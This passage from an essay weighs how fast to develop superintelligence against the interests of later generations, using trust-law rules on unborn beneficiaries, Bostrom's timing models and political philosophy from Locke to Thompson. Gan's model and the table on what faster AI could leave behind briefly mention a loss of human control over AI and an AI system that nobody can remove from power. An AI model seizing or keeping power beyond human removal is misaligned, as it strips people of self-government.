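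A parent or relative with a conflict of interest cannot use these powers, and a trustee with one generally cannot either. PTM Trust and Estate Law's *Fla. Stat. § 736.0303* gives the example of a trustee who must send his accounts to a beneficiary. He should not deliver them to himself as the beneficiary's representative. But he could bind the beneficiary when selling trust property to an outsider, if the sale created no conflict.

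A representative under section 305 has a looser role than a guardian ad litem, the person a court traditionally appoints to protect someone in a lawsuit. Under a draft of Colorado's version, published by the Colorado Bar Association, a representative could consent even when no case was before a court, and could consider "general benefits" to living members of the unborn person's family. This is worrying for anyone who wants independent protection for the unborn, because a representative for Ann's third child could favour a plan partly because it would make Ben and Clara richer.

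### What Ben can and cannot approve

Suppose the Uniform Trust Code governed Ann's fund. The trustee has sold a warehouse to a stranger and asks the family to approve his report for the year. If the trustee sold it too cheaply, Ben would lose as much as a third child would, because they would share the capital equally. Ben therefore has a good reason to check the price, so he can approve the report on the child's behalf. The Code's official comment, quoted by PTM Trust and Estate Law, gives a similar example of an adult child representing unborn brothers and sisters.

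Ben cannot consent on the child's behalf to the family's plan to end the trust, even if he is fond of children, because he would get his money early and the child would get nothing. Ann cannot consent as the child's parent either, because she would take £200,000 of the capital.

Ben's relationship to the child is the same in both cases, but the question is different. Maine Legislature's *§304. Representation by person having substantially identical interest* requires the two people's interests to match "with respect to the particular question or dispute". The official comment makes the same distinction for someone who is first in line to receive the capital. That person may be able to approve a trustee's report on behalf of those next in line, but not the termination of the trust.

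Some states have loosened the test. Illinois General Assembly's *Sec. 304. Representation by person having substantially identical interest* requires only a "substantially similar" interest, despite its title, and only a "material" conflict prevents representation. It also lets a parent who represents one unborn child bind other unborn beneficiaries in a similar position. Delaware has a "material conflict" test too, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. Arizona is stricter in one respect. ArentFox Schiff's *Virtual Representation Statutes Chart* (2021) records that a parent who created the trust cannot represent a child in changing or ending it.

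A disagreement over a £50 fee might not stop Ben from representing the child in Illinois, but one over £200,000 surely would. An article on JD Supra points out that if nobody can validly represent the unborn, a court may need to appoint a guardian ad litem for its order to bind them.

### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

The analogous question about AI is how much risk of catastrophe to accept to get its benefits sooner. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tried to answer it for people who are alive now. Superintelligence is roughly AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. He thinks it could cure diseases and reverse ageing, while about 170,000 people die every day without it. He therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

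In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counted only existing people's interests. He also left out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation or whether digital minds matter morally. In a preface to the forum version, he said he had planned to analyse the risk to humanity's long-term future too, but had left that for later work that "might never get done".

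His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

A launch would raise life expectancy if its chance of success, 1 − x, were more than 40/1,400, or about 3%. It would therefore do so even with almost a 97% chance of killing everyone.

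The threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If AI raised their remaining years from 40 to just 60, launching would lengthen the average life only if the risk were below 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the threshold would be 67%.

### How long the living should wait

Few people face a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom's other models allow for delay, during which safety research lowers the risk but people go on dying. In the basic version, the average number of years that someone alive today can expect is

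40 × (1 − e<sup>−t/40</sup>) + e<sup>−t/40</sup> × (1 − P) × 1,400

Here t is the delay in years, and P is the risk that remains when the delay ends. People die at a rate of 1/40 a year, so e<sup>−t/40</sup> is the share who survive until the launch. The part before the plus sign is the number of years people live during the delay, and the part after it is the number they can expect to live after the launch.

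Bostrom then looked for the delay that gives the highest total. He also tried versions in which people care less about the distant future, enjoy life more after the launch, or value each extra century less than the one before. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best delays are:

| Model | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
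| Future years discounted by 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discounted, and life twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| As above, with extra years worth less and less | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Faster safety research doesn't always mean a longer wait. In the basic version with a 50% risk, launching at once is best if research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, because waiting reduces the risk too little. The best delay is 9.4 years if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, but about a year if it cuts the risk by 99% a year, because the work is soon done.

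Progress on safety will probably not be steady, so Bostrom also modelled development in stages. Once developers have a system ready to launch, they can test it and use it in safety research. He expects rapid progress for a few months, somewhat slower progress for about a year, and diminishing returns after that. In one scenario, the system is ready now and carries a 20% risk, and the best pause is 1.3 years. In another, developers are five years away from having one. If they could speed up that work, the best plan in the model is to launch 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would, after a short pause at the end. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his model of safety tests, the best plan is to launch early if the tests go well and to wait if they go badly.

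Some developments would justify much longer delays. If people became confident that medicine would soon cut age-related decline by 90% without superintelligence, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most people alive today could still expect to see the launch.

He warns that the models alone do not support any particular policy. Nobody has full control over the timing, and a badly designed pause could shift work to less careful developers or the military. It could also become a permanent ban, or let computing power build up so that progress is explosive when the pause ends.

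### Replies from Bostrom's critics

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objected that Bostrom had ignored both future generations and most of what living people want. He suggested that ordinary people would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of everyone dying for the chance to live to 1,000. He also noted that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Haggstrom would require informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

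That would give living people far more say than they have now, but it wouldn't give later generations any.

One commenter on the forum version complained that Bostrom treated the decision about surgery as if the patient's preferences did not matter. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that working out the odds can help the patient choose. He said he did not endorse counting only existing people as a complete moral view, but it might be part of a better one, and he thought it worth finding out what that part implies. He also agreed that people might quote his conclusions without the qualifications.

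These are fair answers to the complaint about the patient. But a heart patient who accepts a 20% chance of dying risks only his own life. If superintelligence kills everyone, it also prevents later generations from being born.

Another commenter said that if earlier generations had reasoned in the same way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom's inequality does imply this. Suppose everyone alive in 1700 had been offered an elixir with a 5% chance of giving them 1,400 more years and a 95% chance of killing them all. Even if they had 40 years left on average, the elixir would have raised their expected remaining lifespan to 70. If only their own lifespans counted, they should have drunk it, but then we would almost certainly not be here.

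### Bostrom's earlier argument for safety

Bostrom had made almost the opposite case in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated that an advanced civilisation could support so many people in the nearby galaxies that each second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would waste 1% or less of the available time, while extinction would waste all of it. By his estimate, someone who wants as many happy lives as possible should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

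The two papers are consistent. Their recommendations differ because Bostrom was counting different people in each. In 2003 he also considered someone who cares only about people who exist or will exist whatever we do, a group that excludes most later people because of the non-identity problem. He said such a person should put more weight on speed and balance the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first. In 2026 he worked out that balance in detail.

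Under the 2003 argument, every life that never begins is a loss. The trust rule includes no such claim, and a representative of later generations does not need one. The representative could argue more modestly that humanity should survive and that whoever lives later should not inherit a disaster.

### An illustration of ten years' delay

This illustration uses Bostrom's basic model with invented risks. Suppose launching superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and ten years of safety research would cut this to 10%.

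| | Launch now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that the launch kills everyone | 20% | 10% |
| Average years ahead for people alive today | 1,120 | 990 |
| Chance that later generations exist, ignoring other dangers | 80% | 90% |

If the launch happens now, the living can expect 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120 years each. If it happens in ten years, about 78% of them will still be alive, with a 90% chance of gaining 1,400 years each. That averages about 981 years per person alive today, or 990 with the nine or so years that the average person lives during the wait. The living therefore lose about 130 years each by waiting, while the chance that later generations exist rises by ten percentage points.

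On these figures, the living and later generations want different things, so the living would fail the conflict test. Their interests are also far from identical. Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the share of people who die at the launch. A launch certain to kill one person in five and one with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone both give the living an average of 1,120 years. For later generations the two launches differ enormously, because the first would leave more than six billion people alive to have children.

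Readers who think nobody loses by never existing can suppose instead that the disaster leaves a few survivors, whose descendants are as badly off as Mira. Anyone speaking for those descendants would have the same reason to prefer the smaller risk.

### Old and young people want different things

The result for the living depends on the death rate. At Bostrom's rate of 1/40 a year, 22% of people alive today would die within ten years. But 170,000 deaths a day for ten years comes to about 620 million, or roughly 8% of the world's population. Bostrom's rate gives the right average remaining lifespan but puts too many deaths in the near future, because deaths are concentrated among the old.

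If 92% of people survive the decade, waiting gives the living an average of about 1,170 years of life, compared with 1,120 from launching now. In that case, the conflict over this particular delay disappears, at least on average.

The average does not show how sharply people's interests differ by age. A healthy 20-year-old with a 1% chance of dying in the next ten years can expect nearly 1,260 years by waiting. Someone in their eighties with an even chance of dying in that time can expect only about 640. Both can expect 1,120 if the launch happens now, so only the 20-year-old should want to wait.

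Bostrom says much the same about age and adds that people who are ill, poor or unhappy have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many people think policy should, usually favours speed. He rejects one argument for delay, that people over about 70 have already had a full life, because superintelligence might restore their health.

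Under section 304, a representative must share the interest of those represented, and popularity is irrelevant. The healthy 20-year-old would therefore represent later generations better on whether to wait these ten years than a large majority of older people would. But their interests match only temporarily. Suppose another ten years of research would cut the risk only from 10% to 9.9%. The young person, now 30, would be more likely to die during the wait than to be saved by it. Later generations would still gain slightly, provided that other dangers were small enough.

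### Do people care enough about their descendants?

Many older people would accept a shorter life for their grandchildren's sake. Bostrom agrees that this favours delaying AI, but thinks the effect roughly cancels out, because younger people also love their parents and grandparents and might want AI launched sooner for their sake. Haggstrom points out that this discussion covers only living relatives, and says he cares about later generations as well.

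In the illustration with Bostrom's death rate, the average person loses 130 years of life by waiting, while humanity's chance of surviving rises by ten percentage points. To prefer waiting, that person would have to value humanity's survival as much as 1,300 extra years of their own life. But this counts every extra year equally, and few people think of their own future that way. Someone who thinks 1,400 years is hardly better than 100 could prefer waiting with much less concern for humanity.

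Concern for descendants makes the living better guides to what later generations would want, but it does not remove their conflict of interest. Ann might adore a third child, but she would still gain £200,000 by ending the trust. The law does not require her to prove how much she would love the child, and she may not know.

### Could faster AI protect later generations?

Waiting helps later generations only if humanity survives the wait. Suppose a successful launch would end every other threat to humanity, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If those threats have a chance d of ending humanity during the ten years, waiting gives later generations a (1 − d) × 90% chance of existing. This falls to 80% when d is about 11%. Above that level, later generations should want the launch now.

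An 11% chance of extinction in ten years would be extremely high. If it continued, humanity would have less than a one-in-three chance of lasting a century. AI might also reduce other dangers without ending them. If it halved them, the risk from them would have to exceed 20% for launching now to be better. Bostrom warns, though, that the world could become more dangerous just before superintelligence arrives, since weaker AI might spread bioweapons or help start a major war. A long pause at that point could be riskier than the same pause today.

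Bostrom summarises work by Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner suggesting that growth might also help later generations, because people spend more on safety as they get richer. Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that we may be living in a "time of perils", able to build weapons that could end civilisation but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing disaster. If so, faster growth could improve humanity's long-run chances by shortening this period, even if it increased the danger at first.

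In 2024, Jones studied how long a society should use AI that raises growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depended strongly on how quickly people stop benefiting from extra wealth. Jones found that the society should accept much more risk if AI also saved lives. As in Bostrom's result, the reason for accepting more risk is mainly what living people stand to gain. If Aschenbrenner is right about the danger, his argument gives a reason for speed that someone speaking for later generations could accept.

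### When a delay suits both sides

The living and later generations often want the same thing when the risk is high and research can reduce it quickly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research on more capable AI. Gan took his starting figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the company had a 75% chance of causing an irreversible loss of human control. Doing safety research first, with at most a year's delay, cut this to 8%.

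The delay was short because the company's computing power kept growing while it waited. A year later, it could repeat its original capabilities research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. Customers lost 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years.

Gan does not assume that losing control of AI would kill everyone. If it would, then in Bostrom's basic model the living could expect to live about 350 years with AI development at full speed, and more than 1,250 with a year's delay. Someone with only a 50% chance of surviving that year would still do better by waiting. Later generations would want the delay too, so they and the living would not be in conflict over it.

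The agreement depends on productive safety research. Gan calculates that if the research were less than 57% as productive as his scenario assumes, no policy could keep the risk below his limit without delaying AI by more than a year. Slowing down without doing more safety research could increase the risk, because existing systems would be in use for longer.

The interests of the living and the unborn begin to conflict once most of the easy safety gains have been made. Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Binder in which the best time to launch is when further delay would add as much danger from other causes as it removed from AI. The living face a much larger danger while they wait, because each of them may die of old age. Waiting endangers later generations only through events that would end humanity or permanently damage its future.

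Suppose again that the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. In Bostrom's basic version, the living should launch after eight months, when the risk is still almost 19%. With today's death rate, they should wait about eleven years. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and a successful launch would remove them, later generations would want to wait about 29 years, until the AI risk was below 1%.

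Everyone in this example except the old and the very ill should want the first few years of delay, so many living people could speak for later generations about those years. After about 11 years, most of the living would gain from a launch that still carried a risk of about 6%, but later generations would want them to wait another 18 years. Ben could not represent a third child whose interests differed that much from his own, and by analogy the living could not speak for later generations about those 18 years.

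## Deciding whether the public may override the trust

Voters could object that the comparison with Ann's family wrongly treats living people as beneficiaries. Ann, Ben and Clara live with a trust that somebody else created, under laws they cannot change, whereas a democratic people creates its own institutions and laws, including the law of trusts. It may be more like a settlor, who can sometimes cancel a trust, or like Parliament, which can rewrite any trust. If so, a steward of advanced AI has no right to tell voters that they need permission from the unborn.

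### The public as settlor

In England, a settlor can revoke a trust only if he kept the power to do so when he created it. Under the Uniform Trust Code, an American settlor can usually revoke unless the terms forbid it. While he can still revoke, section 603 of the Code makes the trustee owe duties only to him. If Ann's father had created her fund as a revocable trust under the Code and were still alive, he could take back the £600,000, and neither Ann nor a third child would have any claim.

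Perhaps living people are like a settlor who can still change his mind, and later generations are like his beneficiaries. Living people maintain and pay for their governments and decide what companies may do. They are also building advanced AI, and could choose not to build it.

But a revocable trust normally becomes irrevocable when the settlor dies, and the founders of many modern states died long ago. The framers of the US Constitution wanted to secure liberty "to ourselves and our Posterity", and today's Americans are part of that posterity. They can amend the Constitution, but they do so under a power the framers wrote into it.

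A settlor who revokes a trust also gets back only what he put in. Living people made the AI systems, but they inherited most of the institutions, and all of the natural world, that those systems might damage. They may be free to do what they want with the systems, but not in ways that damage what they inherited.

The settlor argument is weakest for OpenAI's nonprofit. The public did not found it, and people who give money to a charity cannot normally take it back.

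### The public as sovereign

Parliament's power is much wider than a settlor's. In 1958 it let judges consent for the unborn, after the House of Lords had ruled that they could not. It could pass an Act ordering Ann's trustee to pay everything to Ben and Clara, and English judges would have to apply it. American legislatures have less freedom to take people's property, but voters can change even a constitution if enough of them agree.

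There is also a moral argument for this power. People disagree about how dangerous AI is, how long sick people should wait for new medicines, and what anyone owes to people living in 2150, but somebody has to decide. An election gives every adult citizen an equal say, while the alternatives give extra weight to some people's opinions about future generations.

Democracies don't require unanimity, either. The English philosopher John Locke, in *Of the Beginning of Political Societies* (1689), argued that people who form a community give the majority "all the power necessary to the ends for which they unite". Clara's refusal stops her family from ending the trust, but a voter who loses an election must still obey the law. If a democracy can overrule Clara's objection, it is not obvious why it should need the consent of people who haven't been born.

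One answer is that Clara can vote, campaign and try to win next time, but a person born in 2150 can do so only if there is still something left to vote on.

Having the power to do something is also different from having the right to do it. Ann's trustee legally owns the trust's warehouse. If he sells it to an honest buyer who knows nothing of the trust, the sale is valid and the buyer can keep the warehouse, even if the trust's terms forbade the sale and the trustee misspends the money. The trustee has still committed a breach of trust and must repay the money.

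Similarly, an Act giving Ann's whole fund to Ben and Clara would be valid law, but that would not mean that a third child had agreed or that Parliament had treated the child fairly. Legislatures have lawfully taken land, votes and freedom from people who had no say, and few people now think the laws' validity settled whether those people had been wronged.

By analogy, a statute permitting faster AI development can change what the law requires of a steward, regardless of its effect on later generations, but an opinion poll cannot change the steward's legal duties.

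Somebody still has to decide, and a majority may well have the best claim to do so. But the majority's right to decide about AI could have limits like those on a jury, which has the right to give a verdict but still does wrong if it convicts someone it believes is innocent.

### The guardian nobody elected

A steward who accepts all this might conclude that it should ignore the voters and protect future generations on its own. The political scientist Robert Dahl spent much of his career explaining why people should worry about anyone who reasons this way.

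Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, called the idea "guardianship", after the wise rulers in Plato's *Republic*. Its supporters can believe that everyone matters equally, but they think some people know better than others what is good for everyone and should therefore be in charge. They argue that we already trust doctors and pilots with our lives, so we should also trust experts with the state.

Dahl replied that following a doctor's advice is different from letting the doctor decide whether you have the operation. Experts can advise a government without having the final say. He also argued that the most important choices require moral judgements for which there is no science, such as whether to spend on people alive now when doing so imposes costs on later generations. Even wise guardians, he thought, would probably abuse their power in time. Someone would have to choose them and their successors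 and remove the bad ones, and he did not think supporters of guardianship had explained how.

He had already tested the idea on nuclear weapons in *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture he gave in Chile. He thought they were probably the best case for guardianship, since few subjects were so technical and none had such enormous potential consequences. The record of the actual experts did not impress him:

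- American planners had put several separately aimed warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union did the same, which made arms control harder, as critics relying on common sense had predicted.
- In 1982 the warning centre for North American air defence still lacked a reliable emergency power supply.
- The official in charge of the briefcase holding the president's launch codes, from Johnson's presidency to Carter's, later wrote that no president could open it.

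Dahl then imagined a choice between two strategies. The first would give a substantial chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war came, almost every American would die. The second would make war much more likely, but the war would kill about a quarter of the population. He thought no expert could say which was correct. Choosing when to launch superintelligence is similar, because even people who agree on the probabilities may disagree about which risks to take.

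A company board that defied the public for the sake of later generations would have most of the faults Dahl described. Voters did not choose its members and could not dismiss them. Later generations also cannot contradict the board's claims about what they want, so another board could claim, with equal confidence, that they want AI as soon as possible.

*The Semi-Future Democracy* (Santos Campos, 2024) reports evidence against the suggestion, made by some writers on climate change, that authoritarian governments might plan better for the future. Of the 25 countries that scored highest on an index of concern for later generations, 21 were democracies, and democracies averaged 60 points against 42 for autocracies. But Santos Campos does not want the case for democracy to depend on such results, since an autocracy like China might improve its score.

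Dahl's objection is weaker against a steward who only refuses to act. He was criticising people who want the final say over laws that everyone else must obey. A company that declines to release an AI system does not command anyone, just as a surgeon who refuses to operate does not govern the patient. Voters can still change the law, pay a rival to build the system or have the state take over the company. However, refusal becomes more like ruling if only one company has a system that millions of people need.

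Officials have less freedom to refuse. A minister who secretly ignored a statute because she was worried about its effects in 2150 would be taking the final decision away from the public. She could instead resign, publish her evidence or ask a court to rule, all of which would leave voters in control.

Faster AI development might itself produce guardians. Rost points out that a superintelligent system might have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human elite could have. A different objection, from the philosopher Philip Pettit, would still apply. He defines freedom as the absence of anyone's capacity to interfere with you arbitrarily, so a ruler you cannot challenge dominates you even if he is always kind. Anyone who fears an unaccountable board should therefore also fear an early release that leaves an unaccountable machine in charge.

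Dahl's defence of democracy also raises a problem for voters who want to decide on behalf of the unborn. He thought history showed overwhelmingly that governments fail to protect adults who have no vote. He quoted John Stuart Mill, who asked in 1861 whether members of Parliament ever looked at anything "with the eyes of a workingman". Mill thought they saw labour questions as employers did, but he did not accuse them of deliberately sacrificing workers' interests. Dahl's remedy was to give every adult the vote, but the unborn cannot vote. His evidence is therefore a reason to doubt that voters will look after the unborn, as well as a reason to distrust a guardian who defies the voters.

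### Can a father bind his son?

The idea that living people cannot sign away the rights of later generations is as old as modern theories of government by consent. Locke's opponents said that everybody is born a subject because their ancestors submitted to a ruler and bound their descendants. Locke answered in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that a man must keep his own promises but "cannot, by any compact whatsoever, bind his children or posterity". An adult son is as free as his father, so the father can no more give away his son's liberty than a stranger's.

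Locke made an exception for land. A father may leave his estate on condition that his son joins the same political community, since the estate is the father's to dispose of. A supporter of acceleration could similarly argue that later generations will inherit a world we have improved, and perhaps should accept whatever conditions we attach to it.

But Locke's son can refuse the inheritance. Locke says someone who has only tacitly accepted a government, by holding land under it, can give up the land and leave to join another community or start one somewhere unoccupied. Mira, born in 2150 under rulers she cannot remove, has nowhere else to go if those rulers control the whole world.

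The *Virginia Declaration of Rights* (1776) puts the same idea into a public document, though it also contains much of the sovereign objection. Its second section calls magistrates the people's "trustees and servants", and its third gives a majority the right to reform or abolish a government that fails them. But under the first section, people who enter society cannot "by any compact" deprive their posterity of certain rights, including life, liberty and the means of pursuing happiness and safety.

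On this view, the majority can dismiss its trustees and replace the whole system of government, but it cannot give away the basic rights of people born later. A lawmaker could accept all three sections without contradiction.

Many of the men who adopted the Declaration held other people in slavery, including children born into it. Their conduct shows how easily people can declare that nobody may take away posterity's liberty and then exclude some of posterity from that protection, but it doesn't refute the principle.

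### What usufruct forbids

Thomas Jefferson went further in a September 1789 letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*. He asked whether one generation has a right to bind another, and began from a principle he thought self-evident, that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living".

Usufruct, a term from Roman law, is the right to use something and keep what it produces without destroying the thing itself. Someone with a usufruct over an orchard can eat or sell the apples but cannot cut down the trees for firewood. Ann is in much the same position, since she receives the income from £600,000 but cannot spend the capital.

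Jefferson reasoned that a man's right to his land ends when he dies, so he has no natural right to make the next occupant pay his debts. Otherwise he could "eat up the usufruct of the lands for several generations to come". Jefferson thought the same was true of whole nations, because a group's rights are no more than the sum of its members' rights. By this reasoning, people acting together cannot make their successors pay their debts either.

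He calculated how long a public debt could last. Using a French table of deaths, he worked out that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. After that, most of the adults who could have agreed to the debt would be dead. He concluded that not "even the whole nation itself assembled" could validly make a debt last longer.

Suppose, Jefferson wrote, that Louis XV and his contemporaries had borrowed from Genoa so that they could eat, drink and be merry. They would pay nothing for 19 years, and then the French would pay 12⅝% a year for ever. (A 5% loan would cost this much if the unpaid interest were added to the debt for 19 years.) He thought the next generation would owe the Genoese nothing.

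People who want faster AI can fairly quote Jefferson against an over-cautious steward. He thought no society could make a perpetual constitution or even a perpetual law, because the living may manage the earth as they please during their usufruct. An AI company could not rely on him to tell voters in 2060 that they were bound by a safety policy from 2018.

But today's voters will be dead by 2150, and Jefferson wanted to keep the dead from ruling the living. If his premise stops a company's founders from binding today's voters, it also stops today's voters from binding Mira. It counts just as strongly against ruining what she will govern, since a generation that destroys the orchard uses up its successors' apples as well as its own. *Generational Debt*, from Jefferson's former home, Monticello, takes him to mean that living people have a right only to what they can fairly use in their own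 lifetimes.

Jefferson was writing mainly about debt and law, and his letter's statement that the earth belongs to each generation "fully, and in their own right" sounds more like ownership than usufruct. Even on an ownership reading, the next generation must receive the earth free of the previous one's burdens.

Jefferson's remedy would not work for some of the burdens that AI could create. The French could refuse to pay the Genoese, but Mira cannot cancel a system that controls the police, and nobody can reverse extinction. Jefferson also considered the objection that later people could always repeal an old law. He thought this was no substitute for letting the law expire, because factions, bribery and unequal representation would obstruct repeal. People might find it far harder to remove a technology on which their hospitals and armies depended than to repeal a law.

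### Madison's replies and Burke's tenants

In February 1790, Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He agreed that nature gives the earth to the living, but only in its natural state. Earlier generations have improved it, and those who enjoy the improvements may have to honour obligations that came with them. People may also borrow for purposes that "interest the unborn, as well as the living". If a country borrows to repel an invasion, later generations benefit too, so it is fair for them to help repay the debt.

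Madison's test was whether the costs passed down exceed the benefits. A supporter of acceleration could use it to argue that later generations will inherit cures and wealth in exchange for some danger. This argument is serious and might justify many risks. But the test resembles the question an English judge asks before consenting for an unborn child, so somebody must show that the child would gain, and the approval of living voters does not show that. Madison also had in mind debts, which a successful country can pay off. His test is difficult to apply to a gamble that may leave nobody to receive the benefits.

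He had a stronger objection to requiring actual consent, based on why a majority can bind a minority. He thought majority rule came from an agreement rather than a law of nature, and that in strict theory everyone had to consent to that agreement first. People born later never gave that consent. Unless their silence counts as consent, no existing law would bind them when they grew up, and every law would need a new unanimous vote whenever new members joined.

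This is a good reason not to apply the trust rule to everything a government does. Roads, schools, borders and taxes affect people who are not yet born, and a government that needed their consent could do nothing. But Madison inferred consent only where people had not objected. An adult of 30 who has lived under a constitution without objecting has plausibly consented to it, provided that she could have objected. The silence of an unborn person, or of somebody whose rulers punish complaints, is not evidence of consent.

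Madison still liked the principle behind Jefferson's letter. He hoped American legislators would treat it as a "salutary curb" on imposing unjust or unnecessary burdens on their successors, though he doubted they would.

Edmund Burke, the Anglo-Irish politician, used a similar image later that year to attack the French Revolution, which Jefferson admired. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, reprinted in *Select Works of Edmund Burke, vol. 2*, he wrote that living people are "temporary possessors and life-renters" who should not "commit waste on the inheritance" and leave their successors "a ruin instead of an habitation". Waste is the legal term for lasting damage, such as pulling down the house, by someone who holds land only for a time.

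Burke wanted to preserve old institutions, and Jefferson wanted each generation to be free to replace them. They would probably have disagreed about much of the change that AI will bring. Burke might have objected to handing courts and ministries over to machines within a few years, even if later generations could reverse it. Jefferson would have had less reason to object, provided later generations really could reverse it. But both thought the living had only a temporary interest in something that others would need after them.

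### Leaving later citizens able to govern

The political theorist Dennis Thompson turned this old idea into a principle for modern democracies. In *Representing Future Generations* (2010), he argued that democracies suffer from "presentism", a bias towards people alive now. Voters prefer quick benefits, politicians serve short terms, and governments answer to citizens who can complain. He thought this bias also had a benefit, because a democracy that listens to living people is less likely than other systems to sacrifice a whole generation for some distant utopia.

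Thompson proposed that living people act as trustees of the democratic process, a narrower duty than acting as trustees for everything later people might need. Nobody knows what later people will want, and today's policies will change who they are, as in Mira's case. Adapting Locke's rule that someone who takes land should leave enough for others, Thompson said that present citizens should leave their successors "enough and as good" control over their own government. A more demanding version would have the living increase that control as far as they can without reducing their own.

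This is a good answer to the sovereign objection because a committed democrat can accept it. If today's majority has a right to decide because people should govern themselves, later majorities have the same right, and the living cannot consistently use their own right to destroy it for those later majorities.

Thompson was not writing about AI, but his principle covers some of its dangers and leaves out others:

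| What faster AI leaves behind | Could citizens in 2150 change it by voting? | Does the principle forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody alive | No | Yes, since democracy ends too |
| A small group or an AI system that nobody can remove from power | No | Yes |
| Elections among people whom AI systems constantly watch and manipulate | Only in form | Yes, because control must be informed and competent |
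| A company running essential services under a contract the state can end | Yes, at some cost | Probably not |
| Much lower wages for most people | Yes, at least in part | No, unless it undermines democracy |
| A lasting engineered disease, with elections still working | They could decide how to cope | Not by itself |

The first row is an inference, because Thompson assumed there would be future citizens and so did not have to say whether extinction wrongs anybody. But trustees who are supposed to preserve democratic government over time can hardly be indifferent to the death of everyone who could take part in it.

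The last row shows how limited the principle is. A steward that released a tool for making engineered diseases would have done something terrible even if every parliament survived. The reason this is wrong would have to come from a different source, such as a duty not to harm people or a charity's purpose of benefiting humanity.

The principle also limits people who favour caution. A ban on advanced AI that no later majority could lift would take a decision away from later citizens, as would a board that answered to nobody. A pause that voters can end harms self-government much less, although some people will die while it lasts. Thompson would not let even official trustees for the future overrule a legislature, but they could delay a harmful measure and challenge it in court.

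Santos Campos doubts whether ideas like representation can stretch across centuries. He asks his students whether medieval landlords governed us, and whether long-dead dictators represented us when they spoke about their nation's future. His students disagree, although they all seem to accept that we owe something to future people. His doubt is a fair challenge to Thompson's claim that the living can represent later generations, and it also challenges voters who claim to consent for them. If it sounds odd to say that Roman citizens represented us, it sounds at least as odd to say that they could have waived our objections to what they left behind.

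### Chicago gives away its harbour

Judges have sometimes stopped elected legislatures from giving away what later legislatures would need. In 1869 the Illinois legislature granted the Illinois Central Railroad the bed of Lake Michigan along the Chicago waterfront, for a mile out from the company's tracks and breakwater. The bill originally gave the city control of the harbour, but legislators changed it during its passage to favour the railroad. The grant covered more than 1,000 acres, over three times the area of the outer harbour, and the company could build docks as it pleased or put off improving the harbour indefinitely.

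The legislature repealed the grant in 1873, but the railroad claimed that the land was already its property. In *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892), the U.S. Supreme Court decided for the state, holding that Illinois owned the lake bed in trust for its people so that they could sail, trade and fish there. Under this public trust doctrine, a state may hand over small parcels for wharves, or where the loss does not substantially harm the public's interest in the rest, but it cannot give up general control of a whole harbour.

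The judges reasoned that the city's needs would change, so every legislature had to be free to make its own decisions about the harbour. An earlier legislature could not "give away nor sell the discretion of its successors". This rule is close to Thompson's principle but, unlike his, was binding law.

Still, the judges in 1892 were enforcing a later legislature's decision against an earlier one's, so they were not defying the public's current representatives. A federal judge in Chicago went further in 1990. Illinois had granted about 18 acres of the lake bed to Loyola University to extend its campus, and the legislature had not changed its mind. The judge blocked the project anyway, because the land would pass to a private owner.

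The doctrine has spread to many states, but it has mostly protected water, shores and submerged land. The Supreme Court has since treated it as a matter of state law, so legislatures and judges in each state largely decide what it covers. A government that gave one company irrevocable control over the AI systems running its courts and power stations would be giving away its successors' discretion, much as Illinois did in 1869, but a judge might not apply the doctrine to software.

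### Germany's carbon budget

In 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered how much of a limited resource one generation may use. The country's 2019 climate law required a 55% cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels by 2030, but included too little detail about what would happen after that. Several groups of mostly young people complained that this violated their rights.

The judges started from an estimate of how much carbon dioxide Germany could still emit while doing its share to limit global warming. The law let people use up most of that budget by 2030. Younger Germans would then have to make drastic cuts quickly, and since almost everything people do still causes emissions, the government might have to restrict nearly every kind of freedom. The court held that the law violated the complainants' rights because it did not spread the burden fairly over time. It gave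 the legislature until the end of 2022 to set out what would happen after 2030.

The court did not reject the 55% target itself. It said the state has a duty to protect future generations, but it did not let unborn people sue, since they do not yet have individual rights under the constitution. The complainants won because they were already alive and would still be alive after 2030. A charity similarly has a duty to people not yet born, who cannot enforce it themselves.

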